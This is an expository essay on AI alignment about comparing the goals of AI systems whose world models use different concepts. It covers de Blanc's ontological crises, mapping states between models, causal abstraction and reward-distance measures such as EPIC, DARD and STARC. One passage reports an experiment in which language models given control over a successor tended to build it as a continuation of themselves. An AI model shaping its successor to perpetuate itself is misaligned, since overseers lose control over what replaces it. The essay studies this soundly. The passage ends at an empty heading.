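# Comparing the goals of AI systems that use different concepts

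## Goals, world models and the problem of changed concepts

Two AI systems have roughly the same goal if each would bring about the same outcomes given the chance. This is fairly easy to check when both describe the world in the same terms, and much harder when they don't. Suppose a company has a warehouse robot whose goal is to keep the aisles clear, and later replaces it with a system that tracks free floor space by the square centimetre and has nothing that corresponds to an aisle. Someone has to restate one goal in the terms of the other before comparing them, and a bad restatement will make different goals look the same or equivalent goals look different.

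The problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. It matters there because people give one system a goal and then rely on later systems to keep it.

### The terms

A *world model* is the internal model an agent uses to predict what will happen and what its actions will do. The warehouse robot's world model might predict that a box, once pushed, slides until it meets the wall. Many researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu also notes that no world model has to capture everything, and that different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction. These differences make it hard to compare agents'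 goals.

Engineers often train capable systems without building in any component meant as a world model, so it is fair to ask whether such systems have one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions they must. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of it, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can pursue any goal made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the choices of such an agent alone, one can then compute the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

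√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. The agent pursues the branch that is more likely to succeed, or close to it, so enough of these choices give a close estimate of the transition probabilities. For a transition with probability 0.5, a perfect agent and *n* = 51, the error is at most 0.1. The theorem does not cover agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action, because their choices put no useful bound on the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less idealised settings and less general agents. Neither result identifies the agent's own concepts, though. The theorem of Richens and colleagues takes the list of states as given, so it shows that the agent contains the predictive information but leaves open how the agent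 divides the world into concepts.

An agent's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and properties that its world model uses to describe the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The human owners track the diamond with a single variable, whose values include "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, each recording what is at that point. Both models specify where the diamond is, but they have no variables in common.

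The diamond's location is also an example of a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model posits to explain its observations. The camera in the vault delivers coloured pixels, and the model explains them by positing a diamond at a certain place.

A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 0.75. But the scale is arbitrary. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 4 to Bangkok and 5 to Cardiff represents the same preferences, since each number is four times the old one plus one.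 Two utility functions can therefore differ in every value and still represent the same goal, so goals can't be compared by simply subtracting one set of numbers from the other.

Finally, a *predecessor* is an AI system and its *successor* is the later system that replaces it or that it helps to build. Ordinarily, a company retires one model and switches its customers to the next, but work in which a model helps build its successor has begun to appear in experiments. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open language models on different accounts of what their own use of "I" refers to, then gave them control over a successor. The models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. In one version of the training, "I" meant the model's objective, and any system with the same objective counted as the same self. After that training, the models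 judged another system to be themselves in 80% of answers, up from under 1%. The scenario told them that the other system was identical, including its objective, so they didn't have to compare goals. A model would need to make that comparison to work out whether a successor with unfamiliar concepts had the same objective.

### A goal about temperature

De Blanc (2011) opened the question in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* by imagining an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, as a thermostat does. The agent's world model contains only moving atoms, whose motion determines the temperature. The utility function therefore takes the atoms' movements as input and returns a high number when they correspond to the right temperature.

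Now a quantum model replaces the classical one. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model, which may contain no reference to them. The old utility function *U*: *O*₀ → ℝ assigns a real number to each state in the old ontology *O*₀. The agent now predicts states in a new ontology *O*₁, and *U* is undefined for those states. Similarly, an unchanged spreadsheet formula returns an error after someone deletes the column it refers to.

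De Blanc calls an agent's situation an *ontological crisis* when its goal is not well defined in its new ontology. The agent may predict the world better than before, but it cannot plan towards its goal until it has a way to rank the futures it predicts.

An agent with a fixed ontology would avoid the problem of changed concepts, but De Blanc argues that it would not be very powerful. A programmer who writes a utility function by hand has to understand the ontology it refers to. This favours a simple, early ontology, which a capable agent is likely to outgrow.

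Temperature remained a usable concept after the quantum revolution. Quantum statistical mechanics has its own definition, which agrees with the classical one in everyday conditions. But people constructed that definition, and they knew what they were trying to preserve. An artificial agent would need a procedure for doing the same. De Blanc proposed one that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, but called the procedure ad hoc.

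Christiano and colleagues regard a deep change in physics as a useful way to picture such a crisis, but unlikely to happen. They also describe an AI that predicts society from principles about the spread of ideas without representing individual people, so that what humans care about is at a lower level than anything the AI represents. Their largest worry is that parts of a trained network may work in a way that is neither higher-level nor lower-level than human thinking, and that a person might not recognise as using concepts at all. De Blanc's example is easier to handle because physicists can say exactly how atoms relate to quantum states, while there is no guarantee of a similarly exact account for the inside of a neural network.

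### From one agent to two

A successor trained from scratch never had the old concepts, whereas De Blanc's agent gives them up, but the logical difficulty is the same. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formal set-up that makes this clear. In it, a human and an AI each have a world model with four parts: a space of possible histories of the world, a probability for each history, a space of possible observations, and a rule for what one would observe in each history. The two models share only the observations, such as a video. To answer a human question in the human's terms, the AI needs a map *c*: *S*′ → *S* from its own histories to the human's. If we replace the human with a predecessor and the AI with a successor, we get the temperature problem again, with *S* and *S*′ as the old and new ontologies.

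An agent that moved from atoms to quantum states step by step might keep a record of which new description replaced which old one, and perhaps use both for a time. Anyone could then look up what had become of "temperature". No such record links the goals of two systems that learned separately. De Blanc's procedure does not need one, because he required the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, but a record would help in checking the result. His agent has a second advantage over separate systems, because he assumes that it keeps the same sensors and available actions throughout. He leaves open what to do when these change, and a successor may well have different ones.

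Later writers have mostly started by assuming some link between the two sets of concepts. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay on using a weaker model to teach a stronger one, gives each model its own set of events to which it can assign probabilities, with only the data in common. Its simplest assumption is that every event in the weaker model has a counterpart in the stronger one that leads to the same predictions about the data. The essay is about what a strong model should learn from a crude one that gets something right but is wrong in detail. It treats progress on that question as progress on ontological crises, a problem it still describes as unsolved, fourteen years after de Blanc's paper.

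*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes the much stronger assumption that a linear function, in effect one large table of weights, can convert a sufficiently capable AI's internal features into a human's. The paper cites earlier work that found human concepts represented linearly inside large networks. That work is some evidence that individual human concepts can be found in an AI's features, but it falls far short of showing that a whole human ontology converts exactly, which the paper assumes. The assumption would be much easier to justify if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. This hypothesis claims that many kinds of mind, learning about the same world, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts.

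### Beliefs, concepts and goals

Two systems that behave differently may have different goals, or they may have the same goals but different beliefs or concepts.

Two heating controllers can have the same goal and represent a room in the same way, yet behave differently because their beliefs differ. Suppose both aim to have a bedroom at 20 degrees by morning. One believes the window is shut and runs the heater for an hour, while the other believes it is open and runs the heater all night. If the window is in fact shut, correcting the second controller's belief will make the two behave alike. Decision theorists have a standard rule for such corrections, conditionalisation, which tells an agent how to adjust its probabilities when it learns that something it had already considered is true. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the reasoning behind that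 rule can extend to an agent that comes to entertain a proposition or concept it previously lacked. This is a different kind of change, because the controller's model already included the possibility of an open window, whereas an agent that has never represented humidity has no probability for damp air to correct.

Two AI systems can use the same word for different concepts. Suppose a predecessor and its successor both have the goal of having as many trees in the garden as possible. The predecessor counts any tall plant with a trunk as a tree, while the successor counts only plants whose trunks thicken by adding rings of wood, which excludes palms. Replacing a palm with a birch would leave the predecessor's count unchanged but increase the successor's by one. Comparing the two goals as written would not reveal this difference.

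De Blanc gives an example of the opposite case, in which the categories differ but the desired outcome is the same. An agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its first model divides the corridor into four locations, so its utility function assigns 1 to location 4 and 0 to the rest. A better model divides the corridor into five locations, and a function that assigns 1 to location 5 sends the agent to the same wall. Matching the two functions by label would give the wrong target, since location 4 in the new model is one step short of the end. De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, location 4 might even be the right target, if the corridor is longer than the agent had thought. Even in this simple example, whether the outcome is the same depends on how the locations in the two models are matched.

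A concept may also be missing from one side. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the AI's model contains bacteria, while the human's contains only sickness, which comes and goes unpredictably. Any map from the AI's model to the human's loses the facts about which bacteria live where. The essay tentatively argues that this loss is less serious than it looks, because events that people cannot represent are a problem only if they have consequences that people can represent. That seems right for a goal such as keeping Alice well, at least while people have AI help good enough to trace those consequences, a condition the essay also states. The argument does not help when the goal is about the bacteria themselves.

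Two systems have different goals if they rank options differently even when their beliefs and concepts agree. For example, two travel planners work from the same facts about the same three cities, but one ranks Cardiff first and the other ranks Amsterdam first. Neither more information nor clearer definitions will resolve their disagreement.

These differences are easy to confuse from the outside, because behaviour depends on both a world model and a goal. Richens and colleagues describe the relations as a triangle, in which each inference needs two of the three parts. A world model and a goal determine a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. An observer can infer the goal from the policy and the world model and, by their theorem, can recover the world model from the policy and the goal. Someone who watches the second heating controller run all night, and supposes that its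 world model records the window as shut, will conclude that its goal is a very hot bedroom. Any attempt to infer a successor's goal from its behaviour carries this risk if nobody has yet worked out its concepts.

Comparing goals across ontologies starts with a map between the two sets of concepts. The map allows a *goal translation*, which restates the predecessor's goal in the successor's terms or vice versa. Putting both goals in the same terms makes it possible to measure how far apart they are. Some cases will still have no answer because the old concepts did not distinguish them, and someone has to decide those. For example, a system built to make as much diamond as possible, by a designer who had not heard of isotopes, has no instruction about carbon-14. A different map could have changed the verdict at every stage, so the comparison must also include some check that the map is the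 right one.

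## Carrying a goal across by mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc's procedure keeps the old utility function and maps each state in the new model to the old states it most resembles. The agent then values a new state by averaging the utilities of those old states. Most of the procedure is devoted to finding the map, because the agent doesn't know in advance which states correspond.

### The models and the map

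The procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have *n* hidden states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to another state or stays in the same one, and the agent receives a sensor signal. Each action *x* has a *transition matrix* *T*ˣ, an *n* × *n* table whose column *j* gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action *x* in state *j*. A single *output matrix* *A* gives the probability of each sensor signal in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model, and 1 marks the new one.

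With *n*₀ old states and *n*₁ new ones, the map φ is a table with *n*₀ rows and *n*₁ columns, and each column is a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility function is *U*∘φ, which means "apply φ, then *U*". For a new state *s* this gives

(*U*∘φ)(*s*) = Σᵢ φ(*i*, *s*) *U*(*i*).

If φ matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7, and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7. Because φ maps new states to old ones, every new state gets a value. A map from old states to new ones could miss some new states, leaving the agent no way to value them.

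De Blanc suggests having a program translate the programmer's utility function into a family of alternative ontologies before anyone switches the agent on. The agent would then have a usable goal whichever of those ontologies it came to believe.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It must depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states changes nothing. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning identical except for the names of their states, φ must match each state to its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ must be close to such a matching. Only the near-isomorphic case matters in practice, since nobody replaces a model with a renamed copy. He expects this case to be common because both models describe the same reality.

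### Scoring a map

A perfect match between isomorphic models is reversible, so the method looks for φ together with a companion map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes the companion as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He judges the pair by *bisimulation*, a standard from computer science under which each model can simulate the other. We can simulate the new model with the old one by translating a new state with φ, applying an action in the old model, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should match the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. In the other direction, φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ. The sensor predictions should agree too, with *A*₀φ close to *A*₁ and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀.

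The measure of closeness is *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which scores how badly a distribution *q* approximates a true distribution *p*:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

It is zero when the two are identical. When *p* makes one outcome certain, the divergence is just ln(1/*q*) for that outcome. An approximation that gives the outcome a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, one that gives it 0.01 costs 4.6, and one that rules it out costs infinity. For two matrices, the method adds up the divergences of their columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ minimise

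Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

(The printed formula has an extra map in each output term, so the matrix sizes do not fit, but de Blanc's text makes clear which matrices he compares.)

In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure and objected that it isn't symmetric, since *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) and *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) usually differ. The total is less asymmetric than its parts, because swapping the two models along with the two maps leaves it unchanged. But the choice of measure affects the result, even in a very small example.

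### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tested the method on the corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The agent can move one step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors register the left end, the right end or neither. Every entry in both models' matrices is therefore 0 or 1. In the old model, for instance, a step right moves the agent from place 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 4, and leaves it at 4 if it is already there.

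He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score until none does. Different starting points led to different stopping points. The best of 10 runs gave this φ, in which each column shows how a new place divides among the old ones:

| φ | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
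| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The companion map from old places to new ones was:

| φ⁻¹ | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the goal of standing at the right end, composing *U* with φ picks out the bottom row of the first table, which is 1 for new place 5 and 0 for the rest, so the goal carries over intact. In both models, the right end is the only place with the right-end signal and the only place where a step right changes nothing, so the search had enough information to match the two ends.

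Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second place, a case de Blanc does not consider. Then *U* is 1 for old place 2 and 0 elsewhere, and the translated function is the second row of the table: 1 for new place 2, 0.503 for new place 3, and 0 for the others. The 0.503 was a probability in the map and became a utility when the agent took the average, although nobody had decided that the third place was half as good as the second.

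The translation also changes what the agent does. The agent can't stand still, so in the old model its best option was to step out of the second place and back again, and left and right were equally good. Under the translated function, an agent that adds up utility over time should always step right, which averages about 0.75 per step, compared with 0.5 for stepping left.

The split is largely a result of using Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose φ matched new place 3 entirely to old place 2. In the old model, a step left from there leads to the left wall, which φ⁻¹ translates as the new left wall. The true result, new place 2, would get no probability, and the score would be infinite. Dividing new place 3 between two old places raises the probability of the true result to 0.355. The penalty for confident mistakes is so large that maps which spread out probability tend to score better. A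 measure with a bounded penalty might have led to a different map, and so to a different value for new place 3.

The mapping preserves some goals about the middle of the corridor. For example, "stay away from both ends" gives old places 2 and 3 a utility of 1 each, so new place 3 also gets 1, apart from rounding. Whenever all the old states matched to a new state have the same utility, the new state gets that utility too.

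De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends and roughly true for the old model's middle places, such as old place 2, which returns to itself with probability 0.851. But new place 3 returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and lands on one of its neighbours about 72% of the time. The old model could not have expressed a goal that depends on exactly that place.

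### Where the method stops

The formula compares the two models one action and one sensor signal at a time, so it requires de Blanc's assumption that sensors and actions stay fixed. A successor with an extra arm or a different camera would have matrices with no counterparts in the old model. The same difficulty arises if the new model uses shorter time steps, because one action then covers a different length of time in each model. De Blanc also leaves that case open, along with models that have continuous states.

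The method is also hard to scale. The corridor's φ has 20 entries, but a model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and a map between two such models has about 10¹⁸ entries. De Blanc says that the method is not tractable for large ontologies and that structured ones would need an efficient way to be mapped. Hill-climbing can also stop at a local optimum, which is a map that no small change improves although a better one exists. Even the corridor had several of these, and in a large model nobody could be confident that the best map found was the best possible.

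The method's deepest gap is that it gives no reason why structural likeness should preserve what was wanted. Both models describe the same reality, which is a reason to expect a good map between them, but φ is chosen only for prediction, without using the utility function. Every column of every matrix counts equally in the score, so a map could score well by being accurate about thousands of states that are irrelevant to the goal, even if it was inaccurate about the three that matter. Another reader in the discussion of *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought that looking for specific algorithms was "highly premature" while so many philosophical questions about changing ontologies remained open. The corridor example supports this view to some extent, because the algorithm gave an exact answer to a question about the third place that nobody had settled.

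### Maps that take account of reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, have a similar problem. They want to plan in a simple model and still act well in a detailed one. Their standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

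An *MDP homomorphism* maps the states and actions of a detailed MDP to those of a simpler one. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the map must preserve both transition probabilities and rewards, and that an optimal policy for the simple model then stays optimal when carried back to the detailed one. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an exact homomorphism also preserves the optimal values. The action map can vary from state to state, which relaxes one of de Blanc's restrictions. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means a command to whichever leg isn't planted.

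This method treats the successor's model as the detailed one and the predecessor's as the simple one, and gives each new state the reward of the old state it maps to. The result is *U*∘φ with a deterministic map φ. The rewards then match automatically. If the transitions also match, a plan that was best for the old goal is also best for the translated one, which De Blanc's score does not guarantee.

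An exact match is a strict requirement, and the corridor doesn't meet it. The left wall must map to the left wall, and following the agent one step at a time to the right then forces new places 2, 3 and 4 to map to old places 2, 3 and 4. New place 5 must also map to old place 4, because a step right from old place 4 leaves the agent where it is. But a step left from new place 5 leads to new place 4, which maps to old place 4, whereas a step left from old place 4 leads to old place 3.

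Rosas replaces exact maps with probabilistic ones, an encoder from detailed to simple states and a decoder back, which closely resemble φ and φ⁻¹. The rule for carrying values back to the detailed model has the same form as *U*∘φ. Rosas proves that the error in the resulting values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two quantities: how far the agent is from having solved the simple model, and how much a state can change on the round trip through the encoder and decoder. In small test problems, agents performed almost optimally even when the maps discarded much of the information about states and actions, so a lossy map can be good enough. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) also weakens the case for requiring exact maps, by proving that, under its conditions, some simple models are fully usable for planning even though no homomorphism connects them to the detailed model.

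A *bisimulation metric* turns bisimulation from a yes-or-no test into a distance. Two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to states that are themselves close:

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ { |*R*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*s*′, *a*)| + γ *W*(*P*(·|*s*, *a*), *P*(·|*s*′, *a*)) }.

Here *W* is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states. The distances are defined in terms of themselves, but if we start them all at zero and recalculate repeatedly, they settle on stable values.

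The original metric compares states within one model. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to two models with different states and actions by comparing each action with its closest counterpart in the other model. They also bound the loss from using an old policy in a new model. If every new state maps to its nearest old state, every action maps to its nearest counterpart, and the policy was optimal in the old model, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its match, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a largest distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.2. In tests on random 20-state models, with 100 trials at each of three discount factors, the loss always stayed within the bound, while an earlier measure sometimes underestimated the loss.

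Which states count as alike depends on the reward. If the goal is to reach the right end of the corridor, new place 3 is worth exactly as much as old place 2, since both are two steps from that end. If the goal is to reach the left end, new place 3 is worth as much as old place 3. De Blanc's φ divides new place 3 almost evenly between old places 2 and 3, whatever the goal. A map that fits the goal avoids some needless mixing of old states, but each goal may then need its own map.

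There is a catch, which is that these methods require a reward in both models, and the reward in the new model is exactly what a goal translation has to supply. One can fill it in with *U*∘φ, but the bounds then show only how well old plans serve the translated goal. They can't show that the translated goal is the right one. (How far apart two goals are, once they share a vocabulary, is a separate measurement.)

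### Maps learned from experience

De Blanc's tables would be far too large for a robot with cameras and joints, so later researchers have trained neural networks to find the correspondence. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) supplies some of the theory. It defines two MDPs as *alignable* if structure-preserving maps reduce one to the other, and proves that such maps carry optimal policies from one MDP to the other.

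*Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020) learns maps between two environments without any examples of matching states. Training rewards the same agreement as de Blanc's criterion: translating a state and then predicting an action's effect should give the same result as acting first and translating afterwards. The researchers had to train the predictive model first and then freeze it, because otherwise it and the map could both learn to send everything to zero. They would then agree perfectly, but the map would carry no information. De Blanc avoids this because both of his models are fixed before the search begins. A successor that learned its world model and its translation together, with agreement as the only target, would risk the same failure.

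Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* that matching the dynamics alone doesn't guarantee good performance and may not identify the right map, most plainly in symmetric models, where two maps fit equally well. Their method, QAvatar, learns maps from the new states and actions to the old ones, then checks whether the old estimates of future reward are consistent with the rewards the agent receives in the new environment. It also learns new estimates in that environment and uses a weighted mix of the two, so that a poor match does less harm. This is sensible for robots, because an engineer can usually say what counts as success for the new robot. But a successor AI that already had a correct reward signal in its own terms would not need a translation of its predecessor's goal.

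### Relating models at different levels of detail

The methods so far treat each state as a single item, but people tend to describe the world with variables such as temperature and pressure. *Causal abstraction* relates a detailed model of this kind to a coarse one. A causal model has variables, rules by which some variables determine others, and *interventions*, which set a variable from outside. A map τ translates the detailed model's states into states of the coarse model, and a map ω translates its interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) explains the basic test, called *exact transformation*. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and then applying it in the coarse model.

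A heated room can be described by a detailed model of its atoms or by a coarse model containing only a heater and a temperature. Switching on the heater in the atomic model and then working out the temperature should give the same answer as switching it on in the coarse model. But someone could also speed up the atoms in one corner, and the coarse model has no variable for a corner. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) notes that some detailed interventions amount to only part of an intervention on a coarse variable. Whoever builds the map between the models therefore has to specify which interventions it must respect. For a goal, the obvious choice is everything the successor could do, which may include heating one corner even if the predecessor could only switch the heater on and off.

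This focus on interventions helps with de Blanc's problem of counting every error equally. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) makes clear that a map can satisfy the formal definition of an abstraction and still get causes wrong. Researchers therefore measure an *abstraction error*, the gap between the results of the two routes. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) lets the modeller give more weight to the interventions of most interest, so someone translating a goal could put the most weight on actions that affect what the goal is about. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) takes a more general view, in which an abstraction relates two models with respect to a given set of queries. On that view, a map between ontologies might be reliable for questions about a room's average temperature and useless for questions about draughts.

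*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) allows a coarse model of any granularity to have well-defined answers, but adds links between the model's variables. Learning the map from data is harder. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), the strongest kind of map, which relates the underlying mechanisms of the two models, would require data from infinitely many environments, some of which may be physically impossible.

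Even a map that passes the formal test can produce wrong predictions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a strict form of causal abstraction turns a model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions into one that does not. A successor could therefore understand its own actions correctly but describe them falsely in its predecessor's terms. If it then applied the old utility function to that description, it could choose the wrong action even though its own world model contained no error.

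## Measuring how far two goals differ once they share a vocabulary

Once a translation such as *U*∘φ has restated the predecessor's goal, both goals assign numbers to the same states. In the five-place corridor, each goal is a list of five numbers. The scale of each list is arbitrary, so subtracting one list from the other can make equivalent goals look different. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that subtraction can also make opposite goals look alike. For example, a reward function with tiny values differs little from its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

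When an agent pursues a goal over time, different reward functions can have the same best policies. A reward function can assign a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) to each move from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to that number, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Engineers use it to give a learner hints on the way to a distant reward. The hints don't affect which policy is best, because their discounted total is the same on every endless path from a given state. For example, let Φ be the number of the place in the corridor, and let γ be 0.9. Stepping from place 2 to place 3 adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. Stepping back then adds −1.2, which discounting reduces to −1.08. If the agent goes back and forth forever, the extras add up to −2, as they do on every other endless path from place 2. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020),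 in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that any other added term will, for some reward and some environment, lead to an entirely different set of best policies.

Two systems trained with different hints could therefore have the same goal but very different rewards. A useful measure of the distance between goals has to give zero for such a pair.

### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance and called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by *canonicalising* each reward function, which means putting it into a standard form that is free of shaping:

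*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)].

Here E is an average over states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A*, drawn from distributions that the user chooses. Any shaping in the original reward appears in the averaged terms with the opposite sign, so it cancels. EPIC takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of moves and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation does not depend on scale or constant shifts. The distance is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

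EPIC also limits *regret*, the reward that an agent loses, judged by goal A, if it follows the best policy for goal B. The regret is at most

16*K*‖*R*_A‖₂ *D* / (1 − γ),

where *D* is the EPIC distance, ‖*R*_A‖₂ is the overall size of the reward function, and *K* is larger when the moves the agents really make are rare in the chosen set. The bound is loose. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and equal weight on every conceivable move, *K* can be as high as 50. For a reward of size 0.5, a distance of 0.2 then guarantees only that the regret is below 800, when no policy can earn more than 10. The theorem is mainly useful for distances very close to zero.

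In experiments, the distance predicted agents' scores better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues trained agents to navigate around a wall. Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2, and agents trained on a learned reward at a distance of 0.036 from it scored −5.5. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, scored −27 and −31. Low distance still predicted good scores after the researchers moved the wall.

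EPIC's averages include moves between states that no action connects. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argued that a learned reward function is unreliable on such moves because its training data contains none. For example, the reward it gives a home robot for teleporting across a room is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample next states that are possible or nearly so, then computes the same Pearson distance as EPIC and has the same invariances. They tested both on a reward that matched the true reward, apart from shaping, on every possible move and was random on impossible ones. EPIC gave a distance of 0.64 and DARD gave zero. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than one learned by regression, although agents trained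 on the preference reward scored 33 and those trained on the regression reward scored 82. DARD correctly placed the regression reward closer.

DARD assumes that the environment's dynamics will stay similar, but they may not for a successor. A more capable system could routinely make moves that are impossible in its predecessor's world model. EPIC counts such moves, which is a weakness when judging a robot arm's reward but may be an advantage when comparing a successor's goals with its predecessor's.

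Skalse and colleagues developed a family of distances, STARC, that removes one more irrelevant difference. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either room has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one room and 0 in the other, so the change affects no policy's expected total. One version of STARC replaces each reward with

*c*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S*′)],

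where the average is over the action's possible results and *V* is the expected future reward under some fixed policy. It then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. Regret here is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC provides neither bound for regret measured this way. Its own guarantee measures regret relative to the size of the reward function, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same. EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.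 Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. Distances estimated from samples were less accurate. In a continuous task, where the distance could be as high as 2, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of zero, although the ranking was still correct.

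STARC's stronger guarantee holds for one environment at a time. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance could bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments the agent's choices make no difference and regret is always zero. Anyone using STARC to compare a predecessor's goal with its successor's must therefore choose which system's model of the effects of actions to use. Skalse and colleagues suggest using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will apply, which favours the successor's model if it is more accurate.

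Interpreting a distance also requires a baseline, such as the distance between two goals chosen at random. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are roughly orthogonal, meaning unrelated. It puts their distance at 0.5, but half the distance between two perpendicular arrows of length 1 is 0.71. Two random goals would therefore be about 0.7 apart, where the maximum is 1.

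### Two successors in the corridor

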